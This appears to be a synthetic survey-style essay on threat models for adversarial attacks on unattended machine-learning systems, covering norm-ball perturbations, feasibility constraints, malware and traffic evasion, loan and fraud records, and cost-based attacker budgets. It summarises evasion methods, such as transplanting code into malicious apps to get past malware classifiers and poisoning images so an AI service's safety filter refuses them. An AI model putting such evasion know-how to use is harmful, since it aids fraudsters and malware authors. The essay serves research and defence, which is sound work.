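# Threat models for autonomous decision systems whose inputs and outputs no person checks

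## What a threat model is and what the human observer did in it

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what counts as a successful attack. Security engineers write one before they defend or test a system, because no system can withstand an attacker with unlimited powers, and a claim of security means little unless it specifies the attacker. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea when they began studying attacks on trained models, which are programs that learn from examples to do tasks such as sorting images, flagging payments or steering cars.

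Much of that research developed around image recognition and keeps its assumption that the attacker alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the model's answer. This assumption suits autonomous decision systems badly, because they turn inputs into actions without a person judging each input or output. For example, a fraud filter may block a payment before anyone has looked at it. The model's output goes to a downstream consumer, which is the software or machine that receives it and acts on it. If nobody looks, it is unclear why the attacker should have to hide the change, and much of the standard threat model depends on the assumption that someone is looking.

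### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It calls for one even from researchers with no interest in security, because without one a claimed defence is either impossible or trivial to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly says that an attack success rate has meaning only under a defined threat model, and that rates measured under different threat models can't be compared directly.

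An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition. Many papers use a narrower one, in which the input must also be a slightly altered version of one the model handled correctly, and they call the alteration a perturbation. An attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the model gives one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong answer counts.

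An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker with only black-box access can still train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it and try them on the real target. NIST also reports that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

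### The standard rule

Capabilities are harder to pin down, and here the literature settled on a convention. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules, often unstated, in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by up to a fixed amount, so as to solve

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

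Here $x$ is the starting input, say a photograph as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length, which the attacker adds to $x$. $L$ is the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$, so raising it pushes the model towards a mistake. The expression $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. "Arg max" selects the $\delta$ that gives the highest loss within that budget.

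The subscript $p$ determines how the size of a change is measured. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance, and with $p=0$, it is the number of values changed. All inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x$ form a norm ball. Image researchers often set $\epsilon = 8/255$ with $p=\infty$, which lets each pixel value move by at most eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

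Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, search the ball by projected gradient descent. Each step works out how the loss responds to every pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside. They also bring the defender into the formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

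Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $S$ is the set of perturbations open to the attacker, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when the attacker picks the most damaging perturbation in $S$. For images, Mądry and colleagues wanted $S$ to capture perceptual similarity. They used the $p=\infty$ ball as a stand-in and left better notions of similarity to future work.

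### Three jobs for one observer

No person appears in either formula, but both lean on one, and for three quite different jobs.

One job of the human observer is to supply the correct label. A person looks at an input $x$ and gives it a label $y$, such as "stop sign". The changed input $x+\delta$ keeps that label without anyone looking at it, on the assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that a small enough change does not alter the true class. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as label propagation. It provides labels near any point that a person has already labelled, without further human labelling, but provides none for other possible inputs.

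Another of the human observer's roles is to notice tampering. The budget $\epsilon$ is meant to rule out changes large enough for a viewer to spot, but it is a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a picture has shifted by one pixel, yet for most pictures this is a large perturbation under every norm. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were bad at detecting small perturbations and far better at detecting large ones, and concludes that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as real successes. *SCOOTER* (2025) gathered more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings to test "unrestricted" attacks, which have no norm limit and which earlier papers had described as imperceptible. People easily told the altered images from authentic ones.

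No symbol represents the observer's remaining job, which is to step in when something looks wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations* (2024) observes that if a model reads a stop sign as a yield sign, anyone who can see both the sign and the output can catch the mismatch.

When no person checks the system, a threat model has to establish in other ways what the correct output is, which input changes get noticed, and what stops a wrong output. A person can't tell the correct output for a bank transfer or a burst of radio signal just by looking at it, so correctness has to be defined by facts outside the input, such as whether the cardholder made the payment, or by a written requirement for how the system should behave. If software screens the inputs, the attacker has to satisfy that software's measurements, and it may accept a change that a person would easily notice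 but flag one that a person couldn't see. If nothing screens the inputs, there is no reason to limit changes by how visible they are, and the limit must come from what the attacker can produce, afford or transmit. With no one to step in, the system acts on a wrong output unless a later component blocks it. A wrong output and a successful attack are therefore separate events, and a threat model has to specify which one it counts.

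*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) uses the old limit in a setting like this. Its target is a world model, which predicts what will follow from the current camera image and passes the prediction to other software that uses it to make a decision. The paper rightly measures harm at that decision, for example by how often a verifier's verdict flips. Yet it still restricts the attacker with a $p=\infty$ limit on changes to the camera image. That limit is legitimate for a stress test, but it poorly describes what somebody standing in front of the camera could do.

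### What attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues proposed starting instead from what the attacker can actually do. They sorted attackers into five action spaces, from the most restricted to the least.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A supplied input, with changes no person can detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A supplied input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
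| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a person like a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam that must still advertise; malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The person plays a different part in almost every row. People watching the pirated match are on the attacker's side and will put up with odd cropping. The guards are the only reason the banned visitor needs a plausible face, and Gilmer and colleagues note that without them the same attack becomes unconstrained. Malware has to work on a machine, and human perception may not matter. Removing the observer can therefore move an attack into another row rather than just loosen one limit. In that new row,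 the attacker may have no "starting point" to perturb, as when a spammer composes a message from scratch.

A search for real products, services or systems where an attacker's changes had to be indistinguishable from the original input found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because it gives them deniability or delays detection. But if a subtle change fails, they can usually try a more obvious one.

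Their objection to the field's favourite example is hard to answer. Papers on defences often imagine an attacker who makes tiny alterations to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the designers of these cars have to cope with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks them.

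Records of real attacks mostly support this. NIST recounts that ID.me, an identity-verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else in the second half of 2020. NIST also cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal perturbation. But the sample includes only pages the model classified with low confidence, so it could miss well-optimised attacks, which would aim to produce a high-confidence mistake.

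At least one real case does fit the imperceptible-change model. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network has to get a specific advertisement past the blocker and cannot keep sampling new ones until one slips through. It can download the blocker and study it, and it wants the user to notice nothing. The paper calls the model "entirely appropriate" here, which seems right. But the example works because a user is looking at the page, so it doesn't justify limiting an attacker to imperceptible changes where nobody looks.

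### The case for norm balls

Defenders of norm balls tend to concede that they are unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the Gilmer paper, call the norm-limited threat model "highly limited" but keep it for other reasons.

One benefit of an explicit threat model is that results can be compared, because two laboratories that use the same data, norm and $\epsilon$ are testing the same claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accepts that the usual norms model human perception imperfectly but values them because each gives an explicit threat model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise treats formal constraints as a common basis for evaluation, as well as a practical way to keep inputs valid and attacks undetected.

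A norm ball is also convenient for optimisation and sometimes for proof. If the loss stays small for every perturbation in $S$, no attack within $S$ succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing, which takes a model's most likely answer under random noise, gives provable guarantees for $p=2$ even on large image collections, though NIST notes that it typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

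Adversaries also help test a system's worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An adversary who searches for failures may find it, and if a strong adversary can't, that is good evidence that random events won't trigger a failure either. This argument doesn't depend on a human observer, and it applies fully to software that makes large numbers of decisions unattended.

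A model that resists attacks inside the ball can still fail outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Gilmer and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only the background pixels, leaving the digit legible. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without access to the model's internals, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

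Carlini and colleagues claim that a model which fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. They do not claim that robustness inside the ball carries over to those threat models. Their claim is plausible for photographs, but it assumes that the attacker can produce the points in the ball. NIST describes two papers on network-security and phishing classifiers in which methods from continuous domains such as images generated infeasible examples. If a model fails only at points no attacker can reach, the failure may not threaten the system.

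Robustness in this sense does not ensure that a model draws its boundaries where people do, so a robust model can't be assumed to stand in for the missing labeller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers searched an image generator for 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, such as "lion" against "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the pictures aimed at it, each model matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

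The first four scores had to average about 50%, because exactly one model in each disagreeing pair can match any given answer. The finding is that none of the four came out ahead. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues stress that the pictures did not break the models' robustness within the ball. Training had constrained the models only close to natural photographs, and these pictures lay elsewhere. All the models had the same kind of budget, $p=\infty$ at 4/255, so other definitions of robustness might do better.

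### Where people still matter

Few deployments have no people present, and a threat model should cover who is there, what they can see and how fast they can act.

Some human observers are bystanders. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker posts harmless pictures online, altered so that an AI service's safety filter will classify them as unsafe. Ordinary users pick up the pictures and include them in requests, which the service then refuses. The alterations have to be imperceptible, even though the filter is software, because the attack relies on people continuing to share the pictures.

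Some human observers can take over from the system they are watching. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) used a patch that looks like dirt on the road to mislead automated lane centring. Even at its stealthiest setting, the attack succeeded in more than 97.5% of scenarios. Successful attacks took less than 0.91 seconds on average, while the paper allowed 2.5 seconds for a driver to react, so an attentive driver who waits for the car to swerve is too late. The disguise matters before the swerve, because a driver who noticed something strange ahead could still take the wheel in time.

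When a person makes the final decision, visible failures can defeat an attack. *Position* (2025) argues that users who see a model go wrong stop relying on it, which leaves the attacker with no influence. But the person may not notice the failures. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends testing human oversight like any other security control, because its strength depends on workload, time pressure and access to independent evidence. Operators may lack independent evidence whenever the AI system selects what they see.

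Auditors review a system's decisions after it has made them. Gilmer and colleagues consider a licence plate altered to confuse a traffic camera, and a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger sum. A misread plate invites human review, and a bank teller who compares the cheque's image with the transaction will have the transaction reversed. Such an auditor may not prevent the wrong output but can undo the attacker's gain, so the attacker has to plan for the review as well.

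Software can also take the observer's place. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019) lists four kinds of imperceptibility. In three of them, a human observer fails to notice a change that is small under a norm, a change that is unremarkable in some other way, or an oddity in the model's output. The fourth, "detector imperceptibility", requires that a chosen set of software detectors find nothing irregular in the model's input, output or internal activity. This is the version that an unattended system can use. However, it is only as good as the chosen detectors, and it gives a yes or no instead of measuring how stealthy an attack is.

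## Which inputs an attacker can actually produce

A software detector only matters for inputs that reach it, and many points in a norm ball never would. Either the attacker has no way to make them, or the system refuses them before the model runs. The inputs that the attacker can actually produce and the system will accept form the feasible set. For an attacker who starts from an object $z$, such as a loan application or a program, it is the overlap of three sets:

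$$F(z) = V \cap C(z) \cap J$$

$V$ contains the valid objects, which the system accepts. $C(z)$ contains the objects the attacker can reach from $z$ by changing only things they control. $J$ contains the objects that still do the attacker's job. Disguised malware, for example, must still run. A forged credit history may be valid, but it is outside $C(z)$ because a borrower can't write to the credit bureau's files. A spam message without its link is valid and easy to produce, but it is outside $J$ because it sells nothing.

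### A loan record

A lender works out the monthly instalment $A$ from the loan amount $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$A = P\,\frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. Suppose an attack algorithm finds that the model would approve the application if the amount were 9,000. If the attacker changes only the amount, software that recomputes the instalment gets 298.93 instead of 332.14 and rejects the record, so the attacker has to change both fields. Valid records lie on a surface where amount, rate, term and instalment agree, and a random step inside a norm ball almost never lands on it.

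Categories cause a similar problem. Models usually represent a category with one-hot encoding, a row of zeros with a single one. A small gradient step can produce an impossible payment card, such as one that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.

The borrower controls the amount directly but the instalment only indirectly. They can lower the instalment to 298.93 by asking for less, or to 222.44 by keeping the amount at 10,000 and asking for 60 months. Whether a request serves its function depends on what the borrower wants. A request for 500 might be approved, but it is no use to someone who needs 10,000.

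Research on tabular data (records with named fields, like this one) covers these layers unevenly. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, found that 38 enforced types, ranges and formats, 33 limited which fields could change, and 28 enforced relations between fields. Only 13 did all three, and six considered whether the altered record kept its meaning. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues think preserving meaning is the wrong test for tabular data, because the threat is real whenever the attacker reaches their objective with a feasible record. They seem right, since a borrower who lies about their income does so to change what the record means. Function should therefore be defined by the attacker's objective, and resemblance to the original record matters only where that objective requires it.

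### Where the validity rules come from

Someone who knows the domain can write the rules by hand. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) builds them from arithmetic and comparisons between fields, constants and the record's original values. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for tabular models, lets a user declare that one field equals the sum of two others. Its software checks records within a tolerance and turns each violation into a loss that an attack can reduce. The tolerance is necessary because real records contain rounded numbers. For example, the instalment above is 332.1431 before rounding.

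If the rules aren't written down, an algorithm can mine them from data. *CaFA* (2025) searches for combinations of values that rarely occur together and allows up to 1% of training records to break each rule. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) says the attack perturbs a record field by field according to each field's type. A logic solver then checks the result against the rules, and the attack adjusts records that fail.

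Rules mined from past records may not match the checks that the deployed system runs. If no check enforces a rule, a record that breaks it is unusual but feasible, and a test that excludes it underestimates the attacker. If mining misses a rule that the system enforces, the test counts attacks that the system would reject.

Some papers penalize violations of the rules instead of forbidding them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) searches for the smallest change under the $p=2$ norm that fools the model, and adds a penalty for each violation. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) compares attacks on loan data partly by the sum of their squared violations. Such scores help to compare algorithms, but the lender's software treats a small violation the same as a large one.

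*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that gives less weight to attack successes that use distant or malformed records. By design, the weight never falls to zero, so a record that every real system would reject can still add to an attack's measured success.

### From features back to a real object

Most models take as input a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from an object such as an app or a network connection. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this conversion as $\varphi(z) = x$, where $z$ is the object and $x$ its features. Objects belong to the "problem space" and their features to the "feature space".

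An attack computed on a phone app's features may call for changing feature 4,817 from 0 to 1, for example. To carry out the attack, the attacker needs an actual app with the resulting features. Converting apps to feature lists has no reliable inverse, because many apps may share one list and some lists match no app. Digital images largely avoid this problem because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

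Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints.

| Constraint | What it specifies | Example for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make | Adding code, but not removing any |
| Preserved semantics | What must stay the same, according to a set of tests | The same output for a given test input |
| Plausibility | What must look realistic to a person who inspects the object | Source code that looks hand-written |
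| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the change must survive | A tool that strips out code that never runs |

The attacker then looks for a sequence of transformations $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \models \Gamma$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available transformations, and $T(z) \models \Gamma$ means the changed object satisfies all four constraints. The score $f_t$ is negative when the classifier assigns the attacker's desired label $t$, such as "harmless".

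Pierazzi and colleagues' constraint on available transformations corresponds to control, and their constraint on preserved semantics corresponds to function. They define plausibility mainly through manual tests, so that constraint applies only where an analyst opens the file.

A real change rarely alters only the intended features. To add one call to an Android function, the attacker may also have to add valid parameters and import other code. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

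$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker computed on the features. Because $\eta$ comes from the demands of building a working object, it can raise or lower the classifier's score. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a linear model. Hiding one suspicious feature also inserts another whose weight cancels the gain, so the attacker does better with an edit that looks less effective but has no such side effect and lowers the score by 0.5.

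Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the features fools the model, no real object will fool it either. They also prove that a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can turn every permitted feature change into an object that meets the constraints. Digital images satisfy this condition, which is why image researchers could skip the question of whether a feature change corresponds to a real input. For most other inputs, a successful feature-space attack shows only that a real attack might exist.

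### Programs that must still run

To show that such attacks were practical, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. They only added code, to avoid disturbing the malicious behaviour. They evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a hardened version of it, using a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. An adversarial app took minutes to generate.

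Scano and colleagues dispute how many apps made this way would work. Transplants bring in large amounts of supporting code, and the resulting apps often fail to build. Earlier studies typically checked only that the app installed and started, which is little evidence that malware running in the background still works. Scano and colleagues run the original and altered apps on a physical phone, look for crashes, and check that the security-relevant function calls seen in the original also occur in the altered version. They argue that earlier studies overstated their success rates because they used weaker tests.

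The critics have a competing attack to promote, but their criticism follows from Pierazzi and colleagues' own definition, in which an app preserves its semantics only relative to a chosen set of tests. No test can settle in general whether two programs behave alike. Comparing function calls gives better evidence than checking that the app launches, though it covers only the behaviour that the test run triggered. The threat remains under the stricter standard, since DroidBreaker roughly halved detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners.

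The list of transformations assumed to be available to an attacker may also be wrong. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that analyze a program's sequence of system calls, lets the attacker only add calls, on the grounds that deleting or editing existing ones would break the program. That restriction is sensible for a detector that monitors the program as it runs. A detector that only analyzes the code is easier to mislead. DroidBreaker routes calls indirectly, which hides them from such a detector even though the program still makes them.

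*Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a piece of malware, in which case no search algorithm can find one that evades it. Checking the points in a norm ball can't establish this, because the ball may contain many misclassified points that correspond to no working program.

### Traffic that must cross a network

Intrusion detectors often read a summary of a connection, with fields such as packet and byte counts. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves these summaries towards those of harmless traffic under four rules. No value may be negative, packet and byte counts must be whole numbers, retransmitted bytes can't exceed total bytes, and categories such as the protocol stay fixed. The paper concedes that a summary can obey all four rules and still not match any traffic an attacker could send.

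*PLAA* (2026) gets closer to real traffic by building it packet by packet, with limits on packet rate, payload length and flags. *NetGuise* (2026) repairs its output so that each action on a packet is valid, and reports that some rival methods' successful evasions did not correspond to valid packet sequences. An attacker also controls only one end of a connection, so the attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) is designed to modify only outbound packets, as they are sent. The connection's features also depend on the replies, which come from someone else's machine.

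Even a change that seems feasible can be lost when an attacker turns it into a real input. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined an attack that alters only the gaps between packets. The attack became less effective once the researchers saved the altered traffic as an ordinary capture file and read it back in.

### FraudBench

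All this might be a technicality if infeasible attacks were a small fraction of the total, or if discarding them afterwards gave the right answer. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested both possibilities on financial records. They kept the data, model, attack and budget the same and varied only how they treated the rules:

- Protocol A attacks without enforcing any domain rules.
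- Protocol B takes the same attacks and discards the invalid records afterwards.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack. On loan data, it overwrites the instalment with the value that the formula gives.
- Protocol C2 does the same and also freezes every field that the attacker can't change.

The main attack, CAPGD, is a variant of projected gradient descent for tabular data. It ran for ten steps against a small neural network and could change each processed feature by at most 0.1 ($p=\infty$). Zeng and colleagues counted "feasible flips", cases where the model's prediction changed and the record passed every check, and averaged the counts over three runs.

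| Dataset | Records | Rules checked | B: filtered afterwards | C1: repaired during attack | C2: repaired, with control limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | None; the fields are anonymised | 0.0 | Not run | Not run |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | Valid categories, no negative amounts | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD, Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid categories | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
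| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | Valid categories and ranges | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club loans, filtering left 3.7 successes, while enforcing the rules and control limits during the attack produced 2,832.3. A bank that relied on filtering would wrongly conclude that its model was almost immune. The low count reflects how rarely one algorithm, CAPGD, finds valid records, so it is little evidence about the model or even about unconstrained attacks in general. Square Attack, which needs no access to the model's internals, produced valid records 38.9% of the time on the same loans without any repair, against 0.1% for CAPGD.

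Limiting the attacker's control raised the number of valid flips from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2. The published validity rate under C1 was 73.2%, which implies about 2,830 flips in all, nearly the same total as under C2. The limits therefore did not make the attack better at fooling the model. Most likely they stopped it from wasting flips on fields whose rules the instalment repair did not cover.

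On IEEE-CIS, control limits had the opposite effect and cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues infer that the fraud model relies mostly on fields that a fraudster can't change, whereas the loan model relies heavily on fields that a borrower fills in. Validity and control therefore need to be measured separately. Defenders can also choose features that are hard for an attacker to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses 40 features picked because they are hard to change without the malware's source code.

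The choice of protocol can change which model looks safest. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first of three models without filtering, but XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, ranked first with filtering. Among defences for the neural network, training on adversarial examples helped most under C2, while clipping extreme values did not help the loan model.

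Zeng and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran only three random seeds, and they call the 0.1 budget a stress test because it ignores the money or effort a change would take. They ran the constraint-aware protocols only with CAPGD, which needs gradients and so can't attack XGBoost. The benchmark therefore has no constraint-aware result for that kind of model, which they describe as a common choice in production. The flip count also includes changes in both directions, so it counts good applications that become rejections, which no borrower would want.

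The budget fits these records poorly. With a budget of 0.1, the original category's value stays at or above 0.9 and every other category's value stays at or below 0.1. The repair step therefore always restores the original category, so the simulated attacker can never switch categories, even when a real attacker could easily do so.

For numerical fields, 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, report a standard deviation of 8,357 dollars for loan amounts in a sample of 396,030 Lending Club loans. The attacker could therefore change the amount by about 836 dollars, so the move from 10,000 to 9,000 would exceed the budget. At 1% a month over 36 months, a change of 836 dollars shifts the instalment by about 28 dollars, which is more than the instalment's own budget of about 25 dollars. Because the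 repair comes after the budget check, the final record can lie outside the ball, and the claim that all protocols share one budget is only approximately true.

### Norm balls inside the feasible set

Other studies also add feasibility limits to a norm ball. Niewzwaag and colleagues use a budget of 0.1 too, but let their gradient attacks change only four numerical fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of that credit in use. They measure performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one. Their neural network's AUC was 0.903 on clean data and about 0.87 under the limited attacks. In tuning runs without the limits, the same budget lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.78, so most of the apparent damage depended on fields that the applicant can't change.

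This result looks more like the one on IEEE-CIS than the one on LCLD, although the data come from the same lender as LCLD. The cause is hard to isolate because the two studies use different models, fields and measures, but they also make different assumptions about what a borrower controls. Zeng and colleagues say that a borrower can influence the loan amount and term but can't edit credit-bureau records. Niewzwaag and colleagues fix the amount and term but let the revolving balance vary, which a lender would normally get from a bureau. Both choices are defensible, since a borrower can't edit the bureau's file but can pay off a card before applying. A threat model should state whether an attacker can change only the record or also the facts behind it.

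Restricting which fields an attacker can change doesn't keep the fields consistent with each other. If income rises and debts stay the same, for example, the ratio of debt to income has to fall, but the restriction doesn't enforce this. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) describes a looser version of the same approach, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a step that returns values to their valid ranges. The ban on changing audited fields is enforced only "conceptually", and the correction step is optional in the single-step attack. That attack lowered AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, but it is unclear how much of the loss a real applicant could cause.

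Using the same value of $\epsilon$ does not make such results comparable either, because Zeng and colleagues scale numerical fields by their standard deviation, while Niewzwaag and colleagues scale them by their full range. In the Niewzwaag sample, a tenth of the standard deviation of annual income is about 6,200 dollars. A tenth of the range is about 870,000 dollars, because one applicant reported an income of 8.7 million. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed some outliers before scaling, so their real limit was probably lower. An applicant could type either increase into the form, so deciding which limit is right requires some account of what the applicant would risk by lying.

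## Budgets measured in money and effort

A cost function can measure what an applicant risks by overstating their income, which a norm can't. It takes a starting record $x$ and a changed record $x'$ and returns $c(x,x')$, the amount of money, time or other scarce resource the attacker needs to change $x$ into $x'$, measured in units such as dollars or hours.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector that reads a payment's amount and the device that sent it. It makes little sense to ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but the switch does have a price. In their experiments, the total cost is the sum of the prices of the individual changes:

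$$c(x,x')=\sum_i c_i(x_i,x_i')$$

Each field $i$ has its own price rule $c_i$, which can be a list of prices for switching between categories. Prices can also depend on the direction of the change, since raising a credit score may be expensive while lowering it takes one missed payment. The attacker pays the sum of the prices for all changed fields, whereas the $p=\infty$ norm counts moving ten fields by 0.1 each the same as moving one field by 0.1.

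Prices need not follow distance either. In credit piggybacking, a borrower pays someone with a good credit history to share it. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs 10,000 dollars and moves the borrower's score halfway to the maximum of 1, which gives

$$c(x,x') = 10{,}000\,\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the second change is a fifth of the size. The model is admittedly not fully realistic, because credit agencies don't publish their formulas.

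### Early work on spam

Researchers studied attack costs before norm balls became standard. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth.

In one experiment, getting a message past the filter was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost one, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The test data contained 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of them in their original form and all 481 once the spammer had added words. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's best move missed 93.

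Both players in this game know everything about each other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop that assumption for the attacker, who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker wants the cheapest message that gets through, where the cost is

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here $x^a$ is the message the spammer would most like to send, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$. For example, deleting the product's name should cost more than deleting most other words.

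Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and counted every word change equally. An attacker with a 23,000-word dictionary needed a median of 23 word changes to beat one filter and 10 to beat the other. No solution used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the 16.3% and 27.6% of runs in which the search never found a first useful change.

The search also used a median of 261,000 test messages against the first filter and 119,000 against the second, which the cost function does not count. Even at a hundredth of a cent per message, the messages for the first search would cost about 26 dollars.

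### A budget for each target

According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned costs for norms after the discovery of adversarial examples in computer vision. They bring costs back in two forms. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for a feasible record $x'$ that changes the model's decision and satisfies

$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

A utility-bounded attacker cares about profit. Success with record $x'$ brings a gain $g(x')$, such as the amount stolen, and the utility is the gain minus the cost. The attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches a chosen margin $\tau$:

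$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

If the changes don't affect the gain, then $g(x') = g(x)$, and rearranging gives each starting record its own budget:

$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$$

An attacker who wants a margin of at least 100 dollars will spend up to 1,900 dollars on a 2,000-dollar fraud and up to 100 dollars on a 200-dollar fraud. If the change needed to evade the detector costs 250 dollars, the attacker pays for it on the large fraud and keeps 1,750 dollars. They don't attempt the small fraud because they would lose 50 dollars.

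No single budget describes this attacker. A threat model that assumes a budget of 250 dollars for every payment includes the small fraud, which loses the attacker money, while one that assumes 100 dollars excludes the large fraud, which is very profitable.

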